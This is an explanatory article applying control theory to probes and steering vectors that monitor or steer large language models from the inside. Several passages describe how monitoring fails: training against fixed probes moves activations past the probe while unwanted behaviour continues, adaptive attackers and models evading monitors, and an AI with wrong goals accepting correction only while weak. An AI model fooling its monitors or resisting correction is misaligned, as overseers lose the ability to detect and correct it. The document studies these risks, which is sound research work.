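# Can small monitors and steering modules reliably govern much larger AI models from the inside?

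## What does it mean for a small system to steer a large model from the inside?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A developer can change that behaviour by training the model further or writing better instructions into its prompt. The model also computes many intermediate numbers as it runs, and anyone who controls the machine can read them, or change the model's behaviour by altering them before the model has finished using them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and controlling models through their internals, credits a 2018 paper with first using a small trained classifier to steer a model.

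A common tool for monitoring or steering a model from the inside consists of a few thousand numbers and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, so a company could apply it to every request it serves. It is less clear whether a tool this small can govern a much larger model. Engineers routinely run complicated machinery with simple controllers, so the difference in size does not rule this out, but a few thousand numbers may not capture everything needed to govern the model.

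### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result to it rather than replacing it.

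Each layer does this twice. Its attention block brings in information from the streams of other tokens, in these models only earlier ones. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms what each token's stream holds, one token at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell).$$

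An activation is the vector the model holds at a given layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the layers.

Layers can pass results to one another only through the residual stream, which is narrow compared with the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain as many again. Because all their results pass through the stream, someone who can change only that one vector may be able to influence the rest of the model. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it,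 as some neurons and attention heads seem to do. A change made from outside also persists unless a later layer cancels it.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property of the input or the behaviour, such as whether a request is harmful. To make one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate the two classes. A linear probe then needs one dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results:

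$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \text{and the probe fires if } s > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that its builders choose. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest version averages the dot product over all the tokens in a prompt. It is cheap because the model has to compute the activations anyway in order to answer, so the dot products are the only extra work.

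A probe that works well shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give two reasons. The activation may hold information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses, or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The usual recipe takes two contrasting sets of examples, say prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

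$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{wanted}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{unwanted}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. Every later layer then computes from $h'$ instead of $h$. The model's parameters don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

Adding a steering vector to an activation directly changes the score of any probe that reads the activation at that point, so the new score is no evidence that the steering worked. For example, the toy activation $h = (1, 0, 2)$ scores 2 on a probe with weights $w = (0, 1, 1)$, no offset and a threshold of 3, so the probe does not fire. Using the probe's own weights as the steering vector $v$, with strength $\alpha = 1$, changes the activation to $(1, 1, 3)$ and raises the score to 4, so the probe fires. In general, the score changes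 by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, whatever the model goes on to write. Evidence that the steering worked has to come from later layers or from the text.

Even so, using one vector for both reading and steering is common. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a probe on layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, and uses the probe's weight vector as the steering direction. The researchers chose the layer by how well a probe performed there on examples held back from its training. That is a sensible way to choose a layer for reading, but the same layer may not be the best one for steering.

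The sizes in that experiment are typical. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe on one layer has 8,192 weights and an offset, so the model is about 8.5 million times larger. The probe also reads only one of the 80 vectors that the layers produce for each token.

### The vocabulary of control

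Control engineering already has terms for a small system that steers a larger one. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, introduces them with the example of a furnace and a thermostat, and most of them also fit language models fairly well.

| Term | In a heated house | In a steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant: the system under control | the house and its furnace | the language model |
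| Sensor: takes the measurement | the thermometer in the thermostat | a probe, or a dot product with a chosen direction |
| Setpoint: the value to hold | 65°F | a target reading, such as the typical score on honest answers |
| Controller: turns measurements into a decision | the thermostat's on-off logic | the rule that decides whether to push, and how hard |
| Actuator: carries the decision out | the furnace | the step that adds $\alpha v$ to the activation |
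| Disturbance: what upsets the plant | cold weather, an open door | an unusual prompt, or an unlucky choice of token |

Control is open loop when the controller acts without measuring the result, like a boiler on a timer. It is closed loop when the action depends on what the controller currently measures. The textbook works out the difference for a car's cruise control. Suppose one degree of throttle is worth 10 mph and a 1% slope costs 5 mph. An open-loop controller with a target of 65 mph sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. On the flat this is exactly right, and on a 1% slope the car does 60. A closed-loop controller compares the speedometer with the target and sets the throttle to ten times the difference. The same slope now costs it about 0.05 mph. (It does settle a little low, at 64.4 mph even on the flat, since with no error at all it would apply no throttle.)

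Feedback also protects against errors in the controller's model of the car. If a degree of throttle actually adds 9 mph, the open-loop car goes 58.5 mph, while the closed-loop car still goes 64.3 mph. This protection is limited because a loop that reacts too strongly can become unstable, which is why a public-address system squeals.

Most steering vectors work like a throttle held at 6.5 degrees. Someone chooses the strength $\alpha$ using a set of examples, and the system then adds the same vector at that strength at every token of every answer. If the model responds more weakly on a new prompt than it did on those examples, the system doesn't compensate. A probe that only writes to a log is the opposite case, a sensor with no actuator, and the loop stays open until a person or a program acts on the reading.

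The analogy fits design less well. The textbook notes that a well-insulated house is easier to control than a draughty one, and advises engineers to think about control while still designing the plant. Training shapes a language model to predict text and please its users, but usually not to respond evenly to vectors added at layer 48.

### Three loops

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes a growing body of work that treats a language model as a dynamical system and attaches an outside controller to it. A dynamical system changes over time, so researchers must define what counts as time in a language model. The three reasonable definitions lead to quite different controllers.

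A controller can treat the layers within one forward pass as time steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The setpoint at each layer is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour, and the error is the gap between that and the average on contrasting examples. The controller computes the vector to add from the error at the present layer, the sum of errors at earlier layers and the latest change in the error. These errors are differences between averages over two training datasets, so the loop is closed while the researchers compute the vectors. In the plain additive version, the loop is open when the model later processes a user's prompt, because the vectors added don't depend on that prompt's activations.

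A feedback loop can also run across the tokens of one answer, since each token becomes part of the input for the next and a push on one can alter all those after it. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for this loop. It takes the dot product of each new activation with a fixed direction, expresses it in standard deviations from its usual value, and subtracts the result from a setpoint. This error, together with a running average of recent errors, sets the probability of adding the steering vector at that token. A single lapse raises the probability briefly, and a long drift keeps it high. The controller varies only the timing of the push and not its strength. This is feedback in the full sense because the controller's action depends on the answer in progress. The controller also takes each reading before it pushes, so the reading does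 not simply register that token's own push.

The slowest loop runs across rounds of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments in which probes supplied the training signal for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote answers, the probes scored its activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and the training procedure adjusted a small set of added weights to lower the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weight update is the actuator in this loop, and the model stays changed even if the researchers remove the probes.

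The training loop is also the hardest test of the sensor. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, training soon moved the activations to the safe side of the probes' boundary while the unwanted behaviour continued. The control textbook describes a similar failure at a nitroglycerin factory, where a new worker told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees was found by his supervisor holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which lowered the reading without cooling the batch. When the researchers refitted the probes after every update, the behaviour did improve.

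### How small is small?

The smallest kind of controller is a single vector or a linear probe, which has one number for each dimension of the residual stream and applies the same direction to every input.

An adapter is larger. It is a set of extra trained weights attached to a model whose own parameters stay frozen, like the weights added in the probe-training experiments. Networks that generate a new steering vector for each instruction belong in the same category, although their sizes vary considerably. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) steers Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters using a generator that is a copy of the steered model with its later layers removed.

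The largest of these systems is a separate, smaller language model, which may have billions of parameters and still be much weaker than the model it oversees. It usually works from outside, by reading text, and acts on the inside only when its judgements are used as labels for a probe or as a training signal. The extra size makes it more general. Kramár and colleagues regard language models as better than probes at handling unfamiliar kinds of input, but note that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost.

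Evidence for one of these grades should not count as evidence for another. If a generator built from most of a 2-billion-parameter model steers that model well, we still know little about whether a few thousand numbers could have done the same.

### What counts as reliable

Almost any steering method works on some prompts, so "reliably" needs a definition. A small system governs a large model reliably if it has the intended effect over a stated range of inputs, its side effects stay within a stated bound, and someone can notice when it fails. This standard is weaker than the one control engineers usually apply, since their textbook treats stability as an absolute requirement at all times.

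The condition about range means that a system can't be judged by its average performance alone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes tests by Tan and colleagues (2024) on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, which have 7 and 14 billion parameters. The effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, and on a significant portion of them it was the opposite of what the researchers intended. Such a vector can still perform well on average. It also matters whether the range includes people who are trying to defeat the system. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed probes that Google has deployed, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

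Side effects need a bound because an added vector feeds into every later layer. Barez and colleagues warn that one push may affect several features at once, and Eshraghi and colleagues describe how steering every token reduces fluency more as the push grows stronger. Without a bound, a vector meant to prevent harmful answers could succeed on every input by making the model produce only gibberish.

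Failures in a steered model can be hard to notice because the model may still write fluently and the controller's own readings may look fine. In the training experiments with fixed probes, anyone who watched only the probe scores would have concluded that the method was working. The researchers discovered the failure by also grading the answers, which gave them a second measurement that the controller was not acting on.

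## Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

A linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model is millions of times smaller than the model. Two well-known results from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, are weaker objections to control across such a gap than they seem. According to two theorems from control engineering, what a controller needs depends very little on the size of the system it controls.

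### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published his law in 1956. He pictured regulation as a game. A disturbance $D$ arrives, a regulator sees it and chooses a response $R$, and a table gives the outcome $E$. The regulator tries to keep the outcome the same whatever the disturbance. In this small example it has three responses to six disturbances:

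| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e | c |
| 2 | **b** | f | d |
| 3 | c | **a** | e |
| 4 | d | **b** | f |
| 5 | e | c | **a** |
| 6 | f | d | **b** |

A regulator that always plays α allows all six outcomes, while one that plays the entries in bold allows only a and b. No strategy can allow fewer than two, because no outcome occurs twice in the same column. Each response can turn only one disturbance into a, so three responses can do that for at most three disturbances, and the other three must lead to other outcomes. With $n$ responses to $m$ disturbances, at least $m/n$ outcomes remain.

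Ashby measured variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction. The disturbances here have 2.58 bits of variety and the responses 1.58, so at least 1 bit of variety remains in the outcomes. When some possibilities are likelier than others, entropy, written $H$, replaces the simple count. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify which possibility occurred. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

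$$H(E) \;\ge\; H(E \mid R) \;=\; H(D \mid R) \;=\; H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R).$$

The term $H(R \mid D)$ is the randomness in the regulator's choice, and it raises the minimum variety in the outcomes. If the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, the term is zero and the minimum is $H(D) - H(R)$. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, quotes Ashby's summary, "only variety can destroy variety", and also subtracts a constant $K$ for buffering. Buffering is anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision, such as the insulation in a house.

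A steering vector added at the same strength to every token is a regulator with one response, so its variety is zero. It can shift all the outcomes in the wanted direction, but it can't respond differently to different prompts. A controller that decides at each token whether to push has up to one bit of variety per token, or up to 500 bits over a 500-token answer, even if it consists of only a few thousand numbers. Variety depends on how often a controller chooses and from how many options, so it can't be inferred from the controller's size.

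Some writers on AI safety conclude from the law of requisite variety that people cannot regulate an AI more capable than themselves. A more capable system can get into more kinds of situations, while its human overseers can make only so many decisions in a day. The overseers eventually fall behind, even if the AI is honest and asks for guidance whenever it is unsure. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make requisite variety one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working control loop and sufficient agreement between the goals of a system's parts. They count speed as well as strength, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the furnace is. They also count only the variety that a regulator will actually use, so a powerful furnace doesn't help if its owner never turns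 it up.

However, Ashby's law counts only disturbances that need different responses. The air in a house can be in an astronomical number of states, but a thermostat with two responses can keep it comfortable because almost none of the differences between those states matter. One response, such as stopping a model's answer, can also deal with many different problems if a missing answer is acceptable. The pessimistic argument therefore needs the further premise that more capable AI produces more kinds of trouble that no shared response can handle. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Ashby's law.

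*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further, calling the law a limited tautology and adding that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The criticism is fair where people apply the law without checking its condition. If several disturbances lead to the same outcome even without regulation, the buffering term may account for most of the reduction in variety, and a regulator with little variety may be enough.

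### The good regulator theorem

In a later paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in state $S$, a regulator that chooses $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of $Z$ as low as possible.

Their proof is short. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes plays $r_1$ and sometimes $r_2$, and that these lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix responses only if they lead to the same outcome, in which case mixing does not lower the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state, so that $R = h(S)$ for some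 function $h$.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, which is a loose use of the word. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that $h$ may give the same response in every state. If closing a storm shutter produces the same outcome in all weathers, the simplest optimal regulator keeps it closed, and the shutter's position then gives no information about the weather. Low entropy is also a strange definition of success. In an example the post borrows, a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty counts as an excellent regulator. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly.

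Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, questions whether the theorem covers feedback at all. He objects that a room thermostat measures the outcome, the temperature of the room, and has no information about the weather outside. The post's diagram has no arrow from the outcome back to the regulator. The post's author replies that one can draw a copy of the diagram for each moment and link the copies in a chain. Kennaway doesn't accept this, and adds that precise industrial temperature controllers work from a single temperature reading with no apparent model of their surroundings.

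Conant and Ashby say that the theorem applies to regulators that work from errors, but they consider such regulators inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. A cow can respond earlier, because its skin senses icy air and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. A probe that reads a prompt's activations and blocks the request before the model writes anything has the same advantage, provided it can recognise the cause.

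The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of a controller. The function $h$ can have only two values and ignore nearly everything about the system. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, one that captures all the features necessary for control. That is often sensible advice, and the theorem's title suggests it, but the proof does not establish it.

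### What a controller must contain

In the 1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham gave a more exact answer with the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems, in which effects add up and doubling an input doubles its effect. If a controller must bring the error to zero despite a persistent disturbance, even when the system it controls differs slightly from its description, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

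For example, the cruise controller that set the throttle in proportion to the error always settled a little below its target of 65 mph. Suppose that it instead stores its throttle setting and, at each reading, raises it by 0.05 degrees for every mph of error. As before, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope takes away 5 mph. A car that enters the slope at 65 mph with its throttle at 6.5 degrees slows to 60 mph. The first correction adds 0.25 degrees and brings it to 62.5 mph, the next brings it to 63.75, and the error keeps halving, so the car settles at 65. The same rule works on any constant slope that the engine can climb, and it still works if each degree of throttle adds only 9 mph.

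Engineers call this integral control because the throttle setting is a running sum of past errors. That sum is the internal model. It stays constant when there is no error, just as the slope stays constant, so it can settle at exactly the value that cancels the slope.

A different kind of disturbance needs a different model. If the road keeps steepening by 0.1% between readings, the controller falls 1 mph behind and stays there until the steepening stops. To remove that error, the controller must remember a second number. A road that rises and falls in a regular rhythm needs a pair of numbers that oscillate in the same rhythm. The size of the internal model depends on the kind of disturbance and on how many quantities the controller has to hold steady, not on how many parts the car has. The controller also has to keep the loop stable, which may require it to be larger than the internal model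 alone.

The principle is encouraging if a language model has a steady bias, such as a constant tendency to flatter, because a controller can cancel a constant bias with one running sum. It helps less with changes that come from users, because nobody has a simple equation that generates their next prompt.

### How many bits of feedback?

The data-rate theorem shows most directly that the size of the plant can be irrelevant. It applies to a linear system whose state, a list of variables $x$, changes in steps:

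$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t.$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state and the action affect the next state. In suitable coordinates such a system usually splits into independent modes, and each step multiplies a mode by its own factor $\lambda$, called an eigenvalue. Modes with $|\lambda|$ below 1 die away by themselves, and modes with $|\lambda|$ above 1 grow until something stops them. If the controller learns about the state over a channel that carries $R$ bits per step, it can stabilise the system only if

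$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, Nair and Evans, and others with proving this result under various assumptions about noise and the channel.

Suppose a system has 8,000 variables, nearly as many as the residual stream of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of its modes grow, by factors of 2 and 4 per step, and the other 7,998 shrink. If the controller's estimate places the two growing modes within a square one unit on each side, a step later that square has become a rectangle of 2 by 4 units, which holds eight such squares. The controller needs three bits to identify which of the eight contains the true state. At exactly three bits per step the uncertainty stays the same, and at any higher rate it shrinks. This matches the formula, since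 $\log_2 2 + \log_2 4 = 3$.

Adding another million shrinking variables would not change the number of bits the controller needs. But if all 8,000 modes grew by only 1% per step, it would need about 115 bits per step. Sahai and Mitter show in *The Necessity and Sufficiency of Anytime Capacity* that, on a noisy channel, every unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

The message is only three bits per step, but the sensor and actuator are larger than that. Both are still tiny compared with the matrix $A$, which has 64 million entries. To measure the two growing modes, the sensor computes two dot products with 8,000 weights each, as two linear probes would. Someone has to know which directions to measure, and the actuator has to be able to push on both modes.

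The theorem also guarantees only stability, meaning roughly that the state does not grow without limit. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the minimum rate for stability does not depend on the system's noise, but the minimum rate for keeping errors below a chosen level does. A monitor that must keep a model close to honest answers at every turn may need far more feedback than one that only has to keep it from drifting without limit.

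The formula is less reliable for nonlinear systems, which include language models, although a linear approximation can still give the right rate near a point of balance. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* warns that holding a nonlinear system near one point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses a similar sum to estimate how fast a simulated walking machine's state spreads out, but cautions that this is not necessarily the rate a controller needs. After a fault, a machine can remain perfectly predictable while following the wrong path. Similarly, a language model that consistently gives wrong answers would be stable, but not usefully so.

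### Millidge's argument

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applies this side of control theory to superintelligent AI. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly builds a better version of itself. Spacecraft reach Mars by measuring their course and correcting it on the way, because turbulence would ruin any plan that relied on a perfect launch angle. Millidge compares such a plan to the assumption, made in many discussions of RSI, that developers must give the first version exactly the right values because any error will grow.

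Millidge also argues that controllers are often much simpler than the systems they control. His main example is the PID controller, which combines the present error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error, as Nguyen and colleagues' steering method does. It can balance a pole on a moving cart with much less computation than simulating the cart and pole would take. Other examples are thermostats and animals' hunger and thirst. Developers will almost certainly have to control superintelligent systems with relatively "dumb" ones, and Millidge thinks experience with control suggests that this is "far from impossible in practice".

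The examples are real, but the data-rate theorem suggests they are easy cases. A house tends towards the outside temperature and has no growing modes, and a pole on a cart has only one. Hunger is a better comparison because it governs something intelligent, though Millidge admits that it is not foolproof. People fast for their beliefs and take drugs that suppress appetite, so a capable system can override or tamper with a simple controller.

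Millidge also sets conditions that current steering methods do not always meet. He writes that developers need a decent understanding of their actuators, but not a full one. At the least, an actuator has to push in the right direction, and turning it up has to make it push harder. In Tan and colleagues' tests on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, steering vectors failed that condition by having the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Millidge adds that the actuators must cover all the ways a model can go wrong, and that the sensors must respond before the model has changed too much. He suggests pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement to allow time for tests.

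His readers replied that the hard part comes before any control theory. One wrote that developers have only a vague idea of the setpoint and no reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. With both, the commenter argued, they could just train the model's weights towards the target. That goes a little too far, because such training is itself a feedback loop and a trained model still meets prompts that nobody tested. But the point about measurement is hard to rebut. A controller with a bad sensor will bring the reading to its target while the model is still wrong, as happened in training against fixed probes.

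Millidge is more hopeful about sensors because developers can in theory observe almost everything in an AI, including its weights and activations. He concedes that full observability will probably need significant advances in interpretability, the study of what these values mean. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) also wants control theory at the centre of alignment research, but describes models' internal states as only partially observable. The two positions are compatible if observing a state includes understanding what it means. A developer can record all 8,192 entries of an activation and still not know whether the model is being honest.

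Another reader objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so there is no way to plot a course. Control theory partly answers this. *Stabilizing a System with an Unbounded Random Gain* (2018) proves that a controller can use a limited number of bits to stabilise a system that grows by an unpredictable factor at each step. But the proof assumes that the odds of each growth factor are known, and the system is a single number with an obvious target. A third commenter doubted that AI systems change smoothly enough for this approach, because a small improvement might carry a model across a threshold and suddenly change its behaviour.

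Another reply is that Millidge argues against the fear that small errors will grow, whereas pessimists fear that the first AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Feedback helps with that problem only if the sensor can detect the wrong goals while developers can still change them.

### What the size of a controller depends on

None of these theorems requires a controller to be as large as the plant. The demands on the controller depend on how many disturbances need different responses (requisite variety), how the disturbances are generated (the internal model principle), and how many modes grow and how fast (the data-rate theorem). A larger plant needs a larger controller only if it increases these demands.

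The theorems set only minimum requirements, however. They don't account for the difficulty of choosing the right response, so a controller with enough possible responses may still choose the wrong one. A monitor that either allows or blocks an answer needs only one bit for its decision, but deciding whether a long program contains a hidden attack may take as much skill as writing one. A small probe can succeed at such a task if the large model has already worked out the answer and its activations represent it in a form that a dot product can read.

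An opponent makes the choice even harder. Conant and Ashby assume that the system's statistics stay constant or change slowly enough for a regulator to keep up. A user who searches for prompts that a monitor misses changes those statistics on purpose, as would a model trying to evade its monitor. The disturbances that matter then depend partly on the controller, so a count of disturbances in ordinary traffic will be too low.

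Researchers therefore need to measure how many important disturbances and unstable directions a particular language model has. Even a correct count describes a simplified version of the model, and engineers use robustness margins to specify how far the real system can differ from that version before control fails.

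## When does a controller built on a simplified model work on the real system?

Engineers almost never have an exact description of the system they want to control, and a complete one would often be too large to use. A metal beam can vibrate in infinitely many patterns, and a computer model of heat spreading through a plate can have thousands of variables. Engineers therefore design the controller on a reduced-order model, which keeps only a few of the system's internal variables, and then connect the controller to the real system. They call what the model leaves out unmodeled dynamics. A controller that works perfectly on the reduced-order model can make the real system unstable, depending on how accurate the model is and how strongly the controller acts on the system.

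### A plant with a fast part

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used a plant that is small enough to work through by hand:

$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

An expression like this, called a transfer function, gives the plant's response to an input that oscillates at $\omega$ radians per second, where a full cycle is $2\pi$ radians, or 360 degrees. Replacing $s$ with $j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of −1, produces a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the plant scales the oscillation, and its angle is how far the output lags behind the input. Setting $s = 0$ gives the response to a constant input.

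The first factor doubles a constant input and takes about a second to respond. The second passes a constant input through unchanged and responds in about a fifteenth of a second, so it looks safe to leave out. That gives the simplified model $\tilde G(s) = 2/(s+1)$. For an input that oscillates once every six seconds, the simplified model's output matches the full model's to within half a percent in amplitude and 8 degrees in phase.

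Suppose the controller multiplies the error by a constant gain $k$ and applies the result to the plant. On the simplified model, the output $y$ then obeys

$$\dot y = -(1+2k)\,y + 2k\,r,$$

where $r$ is the target and $\dot y$ is the rate at which $y$ changes. Any deviation dies away, and a larger $k$ makes it die away faster. The output settles short of the target by a fraction $1/(1+2k)$, much as the cruise controller settled a little below 65 mph. On this model a higher gain is always better, since the loop is stable for every positive $k$ and a high enough gain makes the error as small as anyone likes.

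The real plant behaves differently. With the second factor included, stability depends on the roots of

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.$$

A root with a positive real part means that some disturbance grows. A standard test for cubic equations rules out such roots for positive $k$ as long as $31 \times 259$ is larger than $229 + 458k$, which means

$$k < \frac{7800}{458} \approx 17.03.$$

At this limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.5 cycles per second. At that frequency the first factor delays the output by 86 degrees and the second by 94, for a total of half a cycle. A correction meant to oppose the oscillation therefore arrives when the oscillation has reversed, and reinforces it. The plant reduces an oscillation at this frequency to 5.9% of its size, and a gain of 17.03 exactly restores it. With any higher gain, each swing is larger than the last. This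 instability cannot occur on the simplified model, which never delays the output by more than 90 degrees.

The steady error at the limit is still about 2.9%. No constant gain can hold the real plant closer to its target, although a large enough gain would in the simplified model. An integral controller can remove the steady error completely, as it did for the car, but the fast factor that the designer ignored limits its gain too, and therefore how quickly it can remove the error. This controller is stable at every positive gain on the simplified model, but on the real plant it becomes unstable above 4.06.

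### Choosing what to leave out

Leaving out the fast factor was a judgement by eye. For a plant with thousands of variables, engineers need a systematic method, and one of the best known is balanced truncation. Paunonen and Phan (2018), in *Reduced Order Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation*, set out its steps for a stable linear plant with internal variables $x$, input $u$ and output $y$:

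$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

The method begins by working out how strongly inputs excite each internal variable and how strongly outputs reveal it. Two matrices called Gramians hold this information, and they solve the equations

$$AP + PA^{\mathsf T} = -BB^{\mathsf T}, \qquad A^{\mathsf T}Q + QA = -C^{\mathsf T}C.$$

$P$ is large in directions where a modest input can move the state a long way, and $Q$ is large in directions where the state produces a lot of output with no input. Engineers need both, because a variable that inputs barely move can still matter if the output depends on it heavily. Either matrix alone is also misleading because its entries depend on units. Recording a position in millimetres instead of metres makes its diagonal entry in $P$ a million times larger and its diagonal entry in $Q$ a million times smaller.

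The next step removes this ambiguity by changing coordinates until both Gramians become the same diagonal matrix. Its entries, in descending order, are the Hankel singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$, and they stay the same whatever the units. A variable with a small value is both hard to excite and hard to see. The engineer keeps the top $r$ variables and deletes the rows and columns of $A$, $B$ and $C$ that belong to the others. At every frequency, the reduced model $G_r$ then satisfies

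$$|G(j\omega) - G_r(j\omega)| \;\le\; 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n).$$

The plant in the worked example has three internal variables, with Hankel singular values of about 1.102, 0.109 and 0.007. Keeping two variables guarantees an error of at most 0.014, and keeping one guarantees at most 0.232. The one-variable model is roughly $1.47/(s+0.67)$, which overstates the response to a constant input by about 10%. The model chosen by eye, $2/(s+1)$, gets that response exactly right, and its largest error at any frequency is 0.241, so it is about as good as the systematic one.

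The error bound depends only on the values that the engineer drops, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine whether a simplified model will be good. A plant with 8,000 variables has an excellent ten-variable model if each of the 7,990 dropped values is a millionth, because the error is then at most 0.016. If the values hardly decrease, the bound gives little assurance that a small model will be accurate.

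For large systems, however, exact Gramians take too much computation, so engineers approximate them. *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) points out that the classic bound does not strictly apply to a model built from these approximations, and derives new bounds that do. The equations above also assume a stable plant. If some modes grow, a designer usually keeps all the growing modes and reduces only the rest.

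### How much error can the loop tolerate?

Balanced truncation bounds the error of a model that nothing is controlling. A controller feeds that error back into the plant, where it can grow. To account for this, engineers write the real plant as the simplified one with a relative error $\Delta$, and compute the closed-loop response $T$ of the simplified model:

$$G = \tilde G\,(1+\Delta), \qquad T = \frac{k\tilde G}{1+k\tilde G}.$$

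$T$ is close to 1 at frequencies where the controlled output follows its target, and close to 0 at frequencies where it hardly responds. If the loop is stable on the simplified model and $\Delta$ is itself stable, the loop is also stable on the real plant whenever

$$|T(j\omega)\,\Delta(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

This is the small-gain condition. It follows from factoring $1 + kG$, which determines stability on the real plant, into $(1+k\tilde G)(1+T\Delta)$. The first factor cannot cause instability because the simplified loop is stable. The second could cause it only by reaching zero as the model error grows from nothing to its actual size, which cannot happen while the magnitude of $T\Delta$ stays below 1.

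In the worked example,

$$T = \frac{2k}{s+1+2k}, \qquad \Delta = -\frac{s^2+30s}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The relative error is zero for a constant input and 13% at 1 radian per second. It passes 100% at about 10.7 radians per second and peaks at 116% near 21. Raising $k$ keeps $T$ close to 1 up to higher frequencies, where the error is larger.

| Gain $k$ | Steady error | Largest value of $\lvert T\Delta\rvert$ | Further increase in gain before the real plant becomes unstable |
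|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.21 | 17 times |
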